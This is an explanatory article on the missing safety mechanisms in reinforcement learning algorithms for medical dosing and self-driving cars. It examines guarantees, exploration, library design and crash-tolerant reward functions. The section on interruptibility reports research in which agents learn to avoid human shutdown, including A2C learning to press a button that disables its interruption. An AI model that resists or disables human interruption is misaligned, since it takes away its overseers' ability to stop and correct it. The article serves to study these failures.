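# Missing safety mechanisms in reinforcement learning for healthcare and autonomous driving

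## What would a built-in safety mechanism be?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Its best-known successes are in games, but researchers have since applied it to medical treatment and driving, where a bad action can injure someone. A safety mechanism is anything that limits such injury. It may be part of the learning algorithm or something engineers build around it. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how an ordinary RL system works.

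### The learning loop

A hypothetical controller in an intensive care unit sets the dose of a blood-pressure drug every four hours. At each decision it receives the patient's *state*, meaning blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and the doses given so far, and selects an *action*, one of five dose levels. Four hours later it receives the next state and a *reward*, a number the designers define, such as one point if blood pressure stayed in the target range during that period. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network, and learning adjusts this rule. One patient's stay is an *episode*.

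Formally, this is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Patients fit this model imperfectly because monitors and blood tests show only part of their condition.

The controller's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets it as assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 20 steps. For the dosing controller, 20 steps are 80 hours. Even if the designers had included kidney damage in the reward, damage that appeared a week later, after 42 decisions, would enter the return at about 12% of its full weight.

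A *value function* gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning estimates the Q-function from experience and selects the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic algorithms learn a policy and a value function together. These algorithms are usually *model-free*. For example, they estimate how good a drug dose is without predicting what it will do to the patient. A *model-based* algorithm first learns to predict the next state and reward, then plans with those predictions. It tends to need fewer trials, and engineers can check a dose against its predictions before anyone administers it, but any error in the model carries over into the plan.

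### Exploration, recorded data and distribution shift

An RL system cannot find out that an action is good without trying it, so it must sometimes depart from what currently looks best, which is called *exploration*. The simplest method, ε-greedy, selects the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and five dose levels, every level has at least a 2% chance of being chosen at each decision, whatever the patient's condition. At six decisions a day, random selection alone would give a patient the maximum dose about once every eight days. Better methods favour promising actions or add a bonus for rarely tried ones, though in a hospital a dose may be rarely tried because doctors avoid it. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review covering both control theory and RL, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out that exploration can involve unsafe actions,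 which hampers safety during learning.

This is *online* learning, in which the system acts, observes the result and improves. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) names driving and healthcare as the areas where it is dangerous. Developers can instead let the system explore in a simulator, or use *offline* RL, in which the system learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes and takes no actions until training is over. For the dosing controller, the records would be past patients' charts, and the "behaviour policy" that produced them would be the way the doctors chose doses.

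Offline training exposes no patient to a random dose, but it also prevents the algorithm from correcting its mistakes through trial and error. If doctors never gave the highest dose to patients with failing kidneys, the charts contain no evidence of what it would have done, so the algorithm must extrapolate without being able to test the result.

This is one form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. The shift can come from outside, as when a hospital admits different patients or changes its equipment, but the policy can also cause it. A controller that doses differently from the doctors brings patients into conditions that the doctors' patients seldom reached, so its next decision rests on less evidence than the last. A neural network still outputs a dose for these patients, just as it does for any others. Murphy calls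 generalisation to unfamiliar states the main bottleneck for current offline methods. More training data helps, but *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) notes that in complex environments it can be infeasible for a system to encounter every state during training.

### How strong a guarantee is

A *safety guarantee* is a proven statement that harm stays within a set limit under stated assumptions. It requires a measure of harm, usually a *cost*, which is a signal separate from the reward. For example, the dosing controller could incur a cost of 1 for each four-hour period with a dangerous drop in blood pressure. There are three main grades of guarantee about that cost.

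| Grade | Condition | Example for the dosing controller | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | Expected total cost ≤ d | At most 0.5 dangerous drops per patient, averaged over all patients | Ten drops each in 5 patients out of 100, none in the rest |
| With high probability | At each step, the chance of staying within the limit ≥ p | Each four-hour period is free of a dangerous drop with probability 99.9% | A drop in as many as 4.2% of patients over a week |
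| At every step | Cost within the limit at all times | No dangerous drop in any period | Any harm that the cost does not measure |

Brunke and colleagues rank these in much the same order. Their lowest level, "constraint satisfaction encouraged", includes both bounds on expected total cost and methods that merely penalise violations. This grouping slightly undervalues the bounds, which place a proven limit on the average, something a penalty alone does not do. But a limit on the average gives an individual patient little protection, as the table's first row shows.

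The 4.2% in the middle row is the sum of 42 risks of 0.1% each. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed this sum (Boole's inequality). A small risk per step can become a substantial risk over a long stay, so designers who care about the whole stay need to bound the chance of any violation during it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this "joint chance constraint" separately and describes it as hard to solve directly.

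"With high probability" can also describe the learning process rather than a single run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy selected during learning keeps its *expected* cost under the limit. A single run may still exceed the limit, as the paper states explicitly. A claim of "99% confidence" can therefore be about an average, which the experiments can only estimate from a finite number of runs.

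*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a safety guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where K is the number of policy updates covered. With δ = 0.001, that is 90% confidence over 100 updates and none over 1,000. The proof also assumes a smoothness condition, sufficiently small update steps and a solvable safety problem at every update. Even then, it shows only that a policy that starts out safe stays *near* the safe set, at a distance that shrinks as the estimates improve. Qualifications like these are normal in a careful guarantee for a learning system, and designers can compensate for that distance by setting a stricter safety limit than they need.

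Guarantees that hold at every step are the strictest, and they usually reduce reward because the policy must avoid actions that would work well most of the time. Wachi and colleagues also show how a limit on one patient's total safety cost can become a rule for each step. The system keeps a running budget, subtracts each safety cost as it occurs, and requires that the next one not exceed what remains. If the limit is three dangerous drops per stay and two have occurred, the remaining budget is one.

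### When a guarantee holds

A policy that is safe after training may still be dangerous while it learns. Wachi and colleagues therefore record whether each algorithm's guarantee in their survey covers training, the policy after convergence (when learning has settled), or both. Algorithms that limit total cost mostly aim for safety after convergence and only encourage it during training. Those that limit cost at each step typically cover training as well. Offline algorithms count as safe during training because they do not interact with the real environment, and the survey records no other guarantee for some of them.

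A policy proven safe after convergence may still be unsafe in use, because the proof covers only the environment described in its assumptions. If the dosing controller moves to a hospital whose patients respond differently to the drug, the proof may no longer apply, even though the policy has not changed.

### Fallback behaviour

*Fallback behaviour* is what a system does when following its normal policy would be unsafe. It might stop, revert to a fixed dose or call a person. A system can have fallback behaviour without a guarantee, and vice versa.

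Suppose a proof shows that the dosing controller causes at most 0.5 dangerous drops per patient on average. If the pressure sensor slips off, the controller receives a false reading and keeps dosing. The guarantee no longer holds because its assumptions have failed, and the controller has no fallback. Now suppose a pump reverts to a fixed dose and pages a nurse whenever a reading goes missing. This pump has a fallback, but perhaps nobody has shown that the fixed dose suits this patient or that the nurse will arrive in time.

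In robust model predictive control, as Brunke and colleagues describe it, the controller makes a new plan at every step and accepts only plans that end in a region where a simpler, known controller can safely take over. The proof of safety depends on that handover being available and on disturbances staying within known bounds. The caution needed to handle those disturbances usually reduces performance.

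A fallback must still be possible when the system needs it. Wachi and colleagues observe that conventional RL algorithms assume a system can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption fails after a catastrophic action. A useful fallback therefore has to start while recovery is still possible, which requires some warning before it becomes impossible. Stopping can also cause harm. An automated vehicle can aim for a stable, stopped state (its "minimal risk condition"), but abruptly stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure may be the most dangerous option available.

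### Four questions for any algorithm

These distinctions lead to a test that applies equally to a textbook algorithm and to a system at a bedside or on a road.

1. **Does it represent harm separately from reward?** A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which maximises return while keeping expected cost under a limit, does so. A reward that subtracts points for dangerous drops does not, because enough points earned elsewhere can make up for them.
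2. **Does it bound harm?** A positive answer needs a limit, a grade of guarantee, the period it covers and the assumptions behind it. Fewer accidents in an experiment are evidence of safety but not a bound.
3. **Does it detect when its own output is unreliable?** One method that Murphy describes is to train several value networks and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Offline algorithms use this as a penalty during training. For a patient, what counts is whether any such signal is still active when the finished policy selects a dose.
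4. **What does it do then?** Holding the last safe dose, switching to a standard protocol and calling a doctor are all answers. If the policy simply outputs its highest-scoring action as before, then it has no fallback, however good its estimate of uncertainty.

The answers can change considerably depending on whether one asks about the algorithm alone or the whole system. As a small example, *safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of simulated robot-control tasks, compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with PPO plus a "safety layer" that corrects its actions. It also included two methods from control engineering: a planner with a learned model, and a filter based on a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps the system inside a safe region. Plain PPO reduced its violations as it trained but did not match the control methods. PPO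 with the safety layer reached a similar level to theirs but needed far more training data. When the path to be followed ran outside the permitted region, PPO with the layer struggled to balance following the path against respecting the limits, while the planner stayed within them.

Since the learning algorithm was the same with and without the layer, the improvement came from the layer. A practical way to tell whether a protection is built into the learning algorithm is to imagine replacing the algorithm and see whether the protection remains. In the dosing example, the pump's maximum dose, the alarm and the nurse who reviews each change would remain, but a cost limit that shaped the policy during training would not.

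Built-in and added mechanisms can be hard to distinguish when engineers train a protective component together with the policy. Wachi and colleagues list a safety layer among their safe RL algorithms and say it guarantees safety both during training and after convergence, whereas *safe-control-gym* treats such a layer as an addition to PPO. It is clearer to count any component that checks or replaces the policy's output as an addition, even if the component is learned, because a developer can install the policy without it.

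## Does any mainstream algorithm guarantee safe behaviour?

None of the standard online RL algorithms limits harm. In their usual form, they all maximise reward and have no separate cost signal, no way to detect that their own output is unreliable, and no fallback. Several come with theorems, which concern how reliably an algorithm earns reward. So do the features in some of them whose names suggest caution, such as "trust region" or "clipping".

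### What the algorithms optimise

After every action, Q-learning moves its estimate of that action's value towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the problem is small enough for a table with one entry per state and action, the estimates converge to the correct values under certain conditions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) lists these conditions, one of which is that the algorithm tries every action in every state infinitely often. For the dosing controller, that would mean repeatedly giving the highest dose to patients in every possible condition, which a safe system would avoid.

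DQN (deep Q-network) replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network, and the convergence proof for the tabular version does not carry over. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) says that Q-learning with function approximation is "poorly understood" and fails on many simple problems.

A2C (advantage actor-critic) collects a short run of experience and estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and PPO do the same but restrict the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which developers use to fine-tune language models and large driving models, doesn't use a value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and calculates each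 answer's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average.

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is for continuous actions, such as a steering angle or an infusion rate. Its policy outputs one action per state, and training shifts that action in the direction that increases the value estimated by the *critic*, a learned Q-function. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) and SAC (soft actor-critic) are later algorithms for the same kind of problem.

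DreamerV3 is model-based and trains its policy on sequences of events that its model generates. When it acts, it does not use the model to predict the consequences of an action and check them before carrying it out.

Each algorithm in the table gets a "no" on all four questions from the previous section. The last column shows what comes closest to a safety mechanism in each one.

| Algorithm | What it maximises | What theory proves | How it explores | Nearest feature to a safety mechanism |
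|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Expected return | Convergence to the best policy in a small problem, given endless exploration | ε-greedy | Human interruptions do not bias what it learns |
| DQN | Expected return | No general convergence result | ε-greedy | The same, in one small experiment |
| A2C | Expected return, usually with a bonus for randomness | At best, convergence to a local optimum | Samples from a random policy | None |
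| TRPO | Expected return, with limited change per update | An idealised version never lowers expected return | Samples from a random policy | Limit on policy change |
| PPO | A clipped estimate of improvement in return | Nothing as strong as TRPO, which it approximates | Samples from a random policy | Clipping |
| GRPO | Score relative to a group of answers | Relies on the same argument as TRPO | Samples several answers per prompt | Clipping, often with a penalty for moving away from the starting model |
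| DDPG | The critic's estimate of return | A formula for the direction of improvement | Adds noise to each action | None |
| TD3 | The critic's estimate of return | Convergence for a table-based version of its value update | Adds noise to each action | Two critics |
| SAC | Expected return plus randomness | An idealised version converges to the best policy for this objective | Samples from a policy that it keeps random | Two critics |
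| DreamerV3 | Return predicted by a learned model | No convergence or improvement result | Samples from a random policy | A model that could check actions |

### TRPO's guarantee of improvement

The best-known theorem in this group concerns TRPO. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower bound on J, the expected return of a new policy:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · D_max(π_old, π_new), where C = 4 A_max γ / (1 − γ)²

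L estimates the new policy's return using the states the old policy visited. D_max is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies in any state. This divergence is zero when both policies assign the same probabilities to the actions, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. A_max is the largest absolute advantage.

L becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one, because the new policy reaches different states. The second term subtracts enough to cover that error. If the policy does not change, the second term is zero and L equals the old return, so an update that maximises the right-hand side cannot lower the expected return. Repeating such updates gives a sequence of policies whose expected return never falls, which is known as monotonic improvement.

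The theorem covers only what the reward measures. Suppose the dosing controller earns one point for each four-hour period with blood pressure in range. An update raises its average return from 14 points to 15 by using the highest dose more often, but the higher dose cuts off blood flow to some patients' fingers. The update still counts as an improvement under the theorem because the reward doesn't include these injuries. Subtracting points for them would help, but J would still be an average, so better blood pressure control in other patients could offset the injuries.

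The guarantee is also much weaker in practice. With γ = 0.95 and a largest advantage of one point, C is 1,520. An update with a divergence of only 0.01 would mean subtracting 15.2 points, when a perfect stay is worth 20. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical value of C would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm drops the subtraction and keeps the *average* divergence across states below a limit δ. It also estimates advantages from samples, whereas the proof assumes exact values.

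The average divergence can stay small even when the policy changes greatly in rare states. Suppose one state in a thousand describes a patient with an unusual condition, and an update cuts the probability of the usual dose there from nearly 100% to 0.7%. The divergence in that state is about 5, but it adds only 0.005 to the average, so the update is allowed under a limit of δ = 0.01.

Later theory narrowed the gap between the proof and the practical algorithm. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derived a limit on how much return a practical TRPO update can lose. In the notation used here, the limit is √(2δ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)². For the dosing controller with δ = 0.01, it is about 54 points, which is more than a perfect stay could earn in total, so it excludes no possible loss. Reducing it to one point would require a δ of about 0.0000035.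 The original TRPO paper and *Constrained Policy Optimization* both report that TRPO usually does improve from one update to the next, but this is an experimental finding about reward.

### PPO's clipped objective

PPO aims for the same stability with simpler calculations. It maximises

L_CLIP = E[ min( r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ]

where A_t is the estimated advantage of the action taken at time t. Here r_t is not a reward. It is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit. This ε has nothing to do with the exploration rate in ε-greedy, and a common value is 0.2.

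Clipping slows changes to a policy but does not limit where they can end. Suppose the dosing controller gives the highest dose with a probability of 10% in some state, and this dose turns out better than expected. The objective rewards raising the probability to 12%, but this sample provides no incentive to go higher. If the probability rose by the same factor at every update, it would reach 89% after 12 updates.

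The same rule slows the move away from a bad action. If the highest dose earned less than expected, the incentive to lower its probability further disappears once an update has reduced it from 10% to 8%. The policy may take several updates to largely stop using a dose that has already hurt someone, even when the reward reflects the injury.

Clipping in PPO "removes the incentive" to move the probability ratio between the new and old policies outside a set range, as Schulman and colleagues write in the PPO paper, though it does not strictly enforce that range. They also call the objective a pessimistic bound, but it is pessimistic about the estimated improvement in return, not about safety.

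"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares several versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. The version with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restriction, the average was −0.39, because training on one task produced a policy far worse than random. Avoiding such a collapse is a benefit for a system that learns while it operates. But the experiments measured only reward, and an algorithm can learn harmful behaviour even when its training is stable.

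Researchers still use the theory for language models. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipping as an approximation to a trust region. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) both start from the 2015 bound. In these papers, too, the improvement is in expected reward. If a developer fine-tuned a driving model this way, collisions would affect training only as much as the reward function counted them.

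GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the model that existed before fine-tuning. This penalty can preserve that model's behaviour, whether it is cautious or dangerous.

### SAC's entropy bonus

SAC adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. Its objective is the expected discounted sum of

r_t + τ H(π(· | s_t))

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice in state s_t, and τ, the "temperature", sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that the ordinary objective returns as the temperature approaches zero.

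Soft actor-critic sets no limit on harm, and the randomness in its policy can itself be dangerous. That randomness could also make a robot more robust, which is one argument for regarding it as a safety feature. A policy trained to succeed despite its own randomness may cope better with disturbances. *Soft Actor-Critic* also mentions that such a policy can learn several nearly optimal ways of doing a task, so if one becomes unavailable, another may still work.

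The ideal policy for this objective selects actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). If the dosing controller had only two doses to choose from, and one had an expected return one point lower because it sometimes injures the patient, the controller would still give that dose 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. After training, developers commonly switch to the policy's average action, which removes the randomness but adds no check on the action.

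*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) proves that an idealised form of the algorithm converges to the best policy for the combined objective. It also introduces a method that adjusts the temperature automatically. *SACn* (2025) explains that this method works by imposing a lower bound on entropy. SAC therefore solves a constrained problem, but the constraint requires a minimum level of randomness. Replacing it with an upper limit on expected cost would produce a different kind of algorithm that solves a CMDP.

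### TD3's pessimistic critics

TD3 deals with a statistical error in value estimates. Suppose five doses all have a true value of 10, and the critic's estimates are each slightly wrong. The highest estimate will usually be above 10, so an algorithm that keeps selecting the highest estimate will overestimate value. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that this problem also affects algorithms like DDPG, and introduced TD3 to reduce it.

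TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates when it calculates the value of the next state:

target = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, ã), Q₂(s′, ã) )

The action ã is the policy's next action plus a small amount of random noise. The noise gives similar actions similar values, so the policy is less likely to exploit a narrow peak in the critic's estimates.

The lower of the two critics' estimates is a cautious estimate of return, so it leaves out any injury that the reward leaves out. When the reward does include the injury, using the lower estimate may help by making a poorly understood dose look less attractive. But both critics learn from the same stored experience, so they can make the same error about a patient unlike any in that experience.

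TD3 also makes little use of the second critic when it improves the policy. The formula for this step in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on TD3, contains only the first critic. In use, the policy outputs an action without using either critic. A developer could compare the two critics' estimates and call a doctor when they differ widely, but TD3 doesn't include this step. SAC also has two critics, and *SACn* gives the same reason for them.

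### How exploration causes harm

Exploration is harmless in a simulator, and so is GRPO's sampling when nobody acts on the answers. Exploration becomes dangerous when the system learns while treating patients or driving on public roads.

Ordinary training can involve hundreds of thousands of random actions. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that explores with ε-greedy, for a million steps on grids of at most ten squares by ten. In most of their tasks, the exploration rate fell evenly from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 steps, so the algorithm chose about 454,500 of those actions at random. At one decision every four hours, a million steps would amount to about 457 years of patient care.

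DDPG explores by adding random noise to the action its policy recommends. Most of the resulting actions are close to the recommended one, but some can be far enough from it to be dangerous. Suppose the policy recommends an infusion rate of 12 units an hour, rates above 16 are dangerous, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Then 2.3% of decisions would set a dangerous rate, and the chance of at least one in a week of 42 decisions would be 62%.

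The harm occurs because neither method distinguishes unfamiliar actions from dangerous ones. A developer can reduce the noise, but then the algorithm learns more slowly and may miss better actions. Offline algorithms such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) avoid the trials altogether by learning from records.

### Why Q-learning does not learn to resist interruption

One standard algorithm has a proven property related to human control. Orseau and Armstrong studied what happens when a person repeatedly interrupts a system while it is learning. In their example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it undervalues fetching boxes and learns to stay inside. In other circumstances,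 it might learn to disable the off switch.

Whether this happens depends on the update rule. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best next action, even if a person forces the robot to take a different one. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the next action the robot actually took. If a person forced that action and it earned little, Sarsa lowers the value of whatever led up to it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interruptions, using a small example with a discount factor of 0.5. One option earns 1 point per step and is worth 2 points in total, but it passes through a state where a person may interrupt. The other earns 0.9 per step, is worth 1.8 in total and never leads to an interruption. When interruptions occur at least half the time, the first option is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to prefer the second, while Q-learning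 still learns to prefer the first, which is better when nobody intervenes.

Sarsa needs only a small change to gain the same property. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include A2C, TRPO and PPO, are as easy to fix.

This property would be useful in a hospital or a test vehicle, where a doctor who overrides a dose or a safety driver who takes the wheel should not be teaching the system to avoid supervision. But the proof applies to finite problems with endless exploration, and to preserve that exploration, the interruption must sometimes fail when a person presses the button. In one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong give, the probability that the button works is 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant between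 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces this, but an engineer responsible for an emergency stop would sensibly require it to work every time, and the proof would then no longer apply.

Even then, the property means only that interruptions do not distort learning. It does not determine when the system should stop or protect anyone if the human intervenes too late.

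### The 2017 gridworld experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, on this prediction and several other safety problems. In the off-switch task, the agent had to reach a goal through a corridor where it had a 50% chance of being interrupted. A longer route passed over a button that disabled the interruption. A2C learned to use the button, but Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

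The rewards explain A2C's behaviour. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the 2017 environments, gives a score of 42 for the direct route without interruption and 38 for the detour to press the button. An interrupted system loses one point per step until the episode ends at step 100, for a score of −100. The direct route therefore averages −29, so pressing the button earns far more reward. Rainbow's result also depended on a change that Leike and colleagues made to their code so that Rainbow learned from the action it was forced to take instead of the one it had proposed.

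In another task, the system could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which 90% of its actions would be random. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning estimates what the best policy would earn if the system could follow it. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's update learned to avoid the whisky. Ignoring forced actions makes Q-learning indifferent to human interruption, but also leads it to underestimate the danger of its own random actions.

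The result most relevant to harm came from a task in which a robot had to cross an island without entering the water. At every step, the environment supplied the robot's distance from the water as a safety constraint, but neither algorithm had any means of using it. With each algorithm, the robot entered the water more than 100 times before it learned to reach the goal.

Rainbow and A2C also failed when the environment changed after training. In a task with a lake of lava, the researchers moved the safe crossing by one square. Average scores fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some of the trained systems ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. They had no way to recognise that the layout was new or to respond to the change.

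These results are old and come from very simple environments, and the researchers discarded the worst 25% of training runs because A2C was often unstable. Modern algorithms learn far more capable policies, but the failure on the island came from the structure of the tested algorithms, and standard PPO and SAC still have no built-in way to include a safety constraint.

### What software libraries include

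Most developers use a library instead of writing these algorithms themselves, and the common libraries reflect the same design. Many follow the interface of Gymnasium, a standard for RL environments. After each action, the environment returns an observation, a single reward, two signals that mark the end of an episode, and a dictionary of extra information, with no separate field for safety violations. A developer can record dangerous drops in blood pressure in the dictionary, but standard PPO will not learn from them.

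Stable-Baselines3, a popular library, includes A2C, DQN, PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, but no algorithm for constrained problems. Its companion package adds a version of PPO with *action masking*, which sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. RLlib, a library for large-scale training, provides masking as an example for developers to adapt. CleanRL puts each algorithm in a single file that is easy to read and change, so researchers add a safeguard by editing that file.

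Masking can completely prevent a forbidden dose, which makes it stronger than anything in the algorithms. But the developer must specify which doses to forbid for which patients. Under the distinction drawn earlier, masking is an addition to the policy. Developers can also end an episode when a simulated patient's blood pressure collapses, or stop training automatically under conditions they choose. Ending an episode resets a simulator to a healthy starting state, which is not possible with a real patient.

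OmniSafe is a specialised library for safe RL. Its environments return a cost alongside the reward, and it includes algorithms that try to keep the expected cost below a limit the user sets. Developers have to know about OmniSafe and choose it. With an ordinary library, the simplest way to make PPO respond to a dangerous drop in blood pressure is to subtract points from the reward.

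## Can danger be handled by penalising it in the reward?

Subtracting points for harm gives a standard algorithm an incentive to avoid it, but an algorithm that maximises total reward will still cause harm whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. Safety therefore depends on the size of the penalty, and a penalty large enough to protect people can prevent the algorithm from learning at all.

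### The break-even crash rate

Suppose a driving policy earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 1,000 points per collision. If it crashes once every D kilometres on average, its expected score per kilometre is

1 − 1,000/D

A parked car scores zero, so the policy scores higher whenever D is above 1,000. For example, a policy that crashes every 2,000 km earns half a point per kilometre.

Human drivers crash far less often. US police recorded about 6.18 million crashes over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles in 2024, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. Those crashes involved 10.9 million vehicles, according to a National Safety Council summary, so the average driver is in one about every 484,000 km. The council's own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is one every 228,000 km. The example reward therefore favours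 driving over parking even for a policy that crashes 230 to 480 times as often as a person.

Some real systems are close to the break-even point. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, or once every 535 km, which they estimated to be roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Under the example reward, this system would score higher by staying parked than by driving. If its developers halved the crash rate, it would score higher by driving.

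Scoring higher than a parked car is also a low standard. Suppose a cautious policy drives 50 km in an hour and crashes once every 500,000 km, while a faster one drives 60 km and crashes once every 10,000 km. The cautious policy scores 49.9 points an hour and the faster one 54, although the faster one crashes 60 times as often per hour. Raising the crash penalty to 484,000 points would reverse this ranking and move the break-even crash rate to the human rate.

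### What published driving rewards accept

Researchers have usually chosen much smaller penalties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. It examined ten in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them, and developed eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw, while failing any of the others is a warning.

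| Check | What it looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the car drives, added to speed up learning, that may change which policy is best | Shaping in at least 13 of 19 |
| Preference order | A worse trip that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and parking score equally | Far too high in the other 2 |
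| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic case |
| Missing outcomes | Harms or benefits that the reward leaves out | Passenger comfort given as an example |
| Double counting | One outcome that enters the reward twice | Collision and repair costs given as an example |
| Trial and error | Weights that researchers tuned until the policy looked right | All 8 teams that described their process |
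| Incomplete description | Missing details of the learning problem | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. This covered nine of the ten papers, since collisions were impossible in the tenth. One of the seven rewards that failed came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave one point per metre and, on Knox and colleagues' reading, subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Crashing halfway along a 1 km route scored 501, compared with zero for staying parked.

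The third check calculates the break-even point for the two rewards that passed the second check. One of them was for crossing an intersection. On Knox and colleagues' assumptions, a successful crossing scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a crash scores −10.1. Compared with waiting, a success gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1, so the break-even point is about five successful crossings per crash, or one collision every 0.11 km.

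The other reward subtracts more than 2,300 points for a collision at the policy's average speed, yet its break-even point is only 1.02 km per collision. Each trip is 40 metres long, and a car loses 120 points if it stays parked but only 31 if it completes the trip. About 25 successful trips therefore offset a crash, so the size of a penalty means little without comparing it with the rest of the reward.

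All nine rewards would allow more crashes than Knox and colleagues estimate for legally drunk drivers aged 16 or 17, and even the strictest would allow about 2,000 times as many. These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine tasks was a racing game. The rewards were also written for simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. But one crash per five crossings would be unacceptable on a road under any reasonable assumptions.

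Knox and colleagues recommend that designers reward outcomes rather than driving style, and keep any shaping separate from the true reward. They also recommend comparing the reward's risk tolerance with one that people would accept, and publishing the whole specification. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that no safety standard it examined defines safety in a form that designers could use to set the reward's weights.

 

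*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* also notes that designers set the collision penalty by hand. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as a common unit, since governments already put a value on preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation valued it at $11.6 million for 2020. This makes the penalty explicit in dollars, but the break-even problem remains. If each kilometre were worth $1 and deaths were the only harm counted, driving would earn more reward than parking as long as the car caused fewer than one death per 11.6 million km. NHTSA's figures for 2024 imply that the actual US rate is one per 135 million km.

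Newer reward functions still penalise collisions only lightly. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 0.75 without ending the episode. A car that hits another vehicle and then reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25, more than a car that stays parked. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) scales the penalty with speed and draws its weight at random between 0 and 1. Even at the maximum weight, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, as much as the car gains by reaching eight waypoints.

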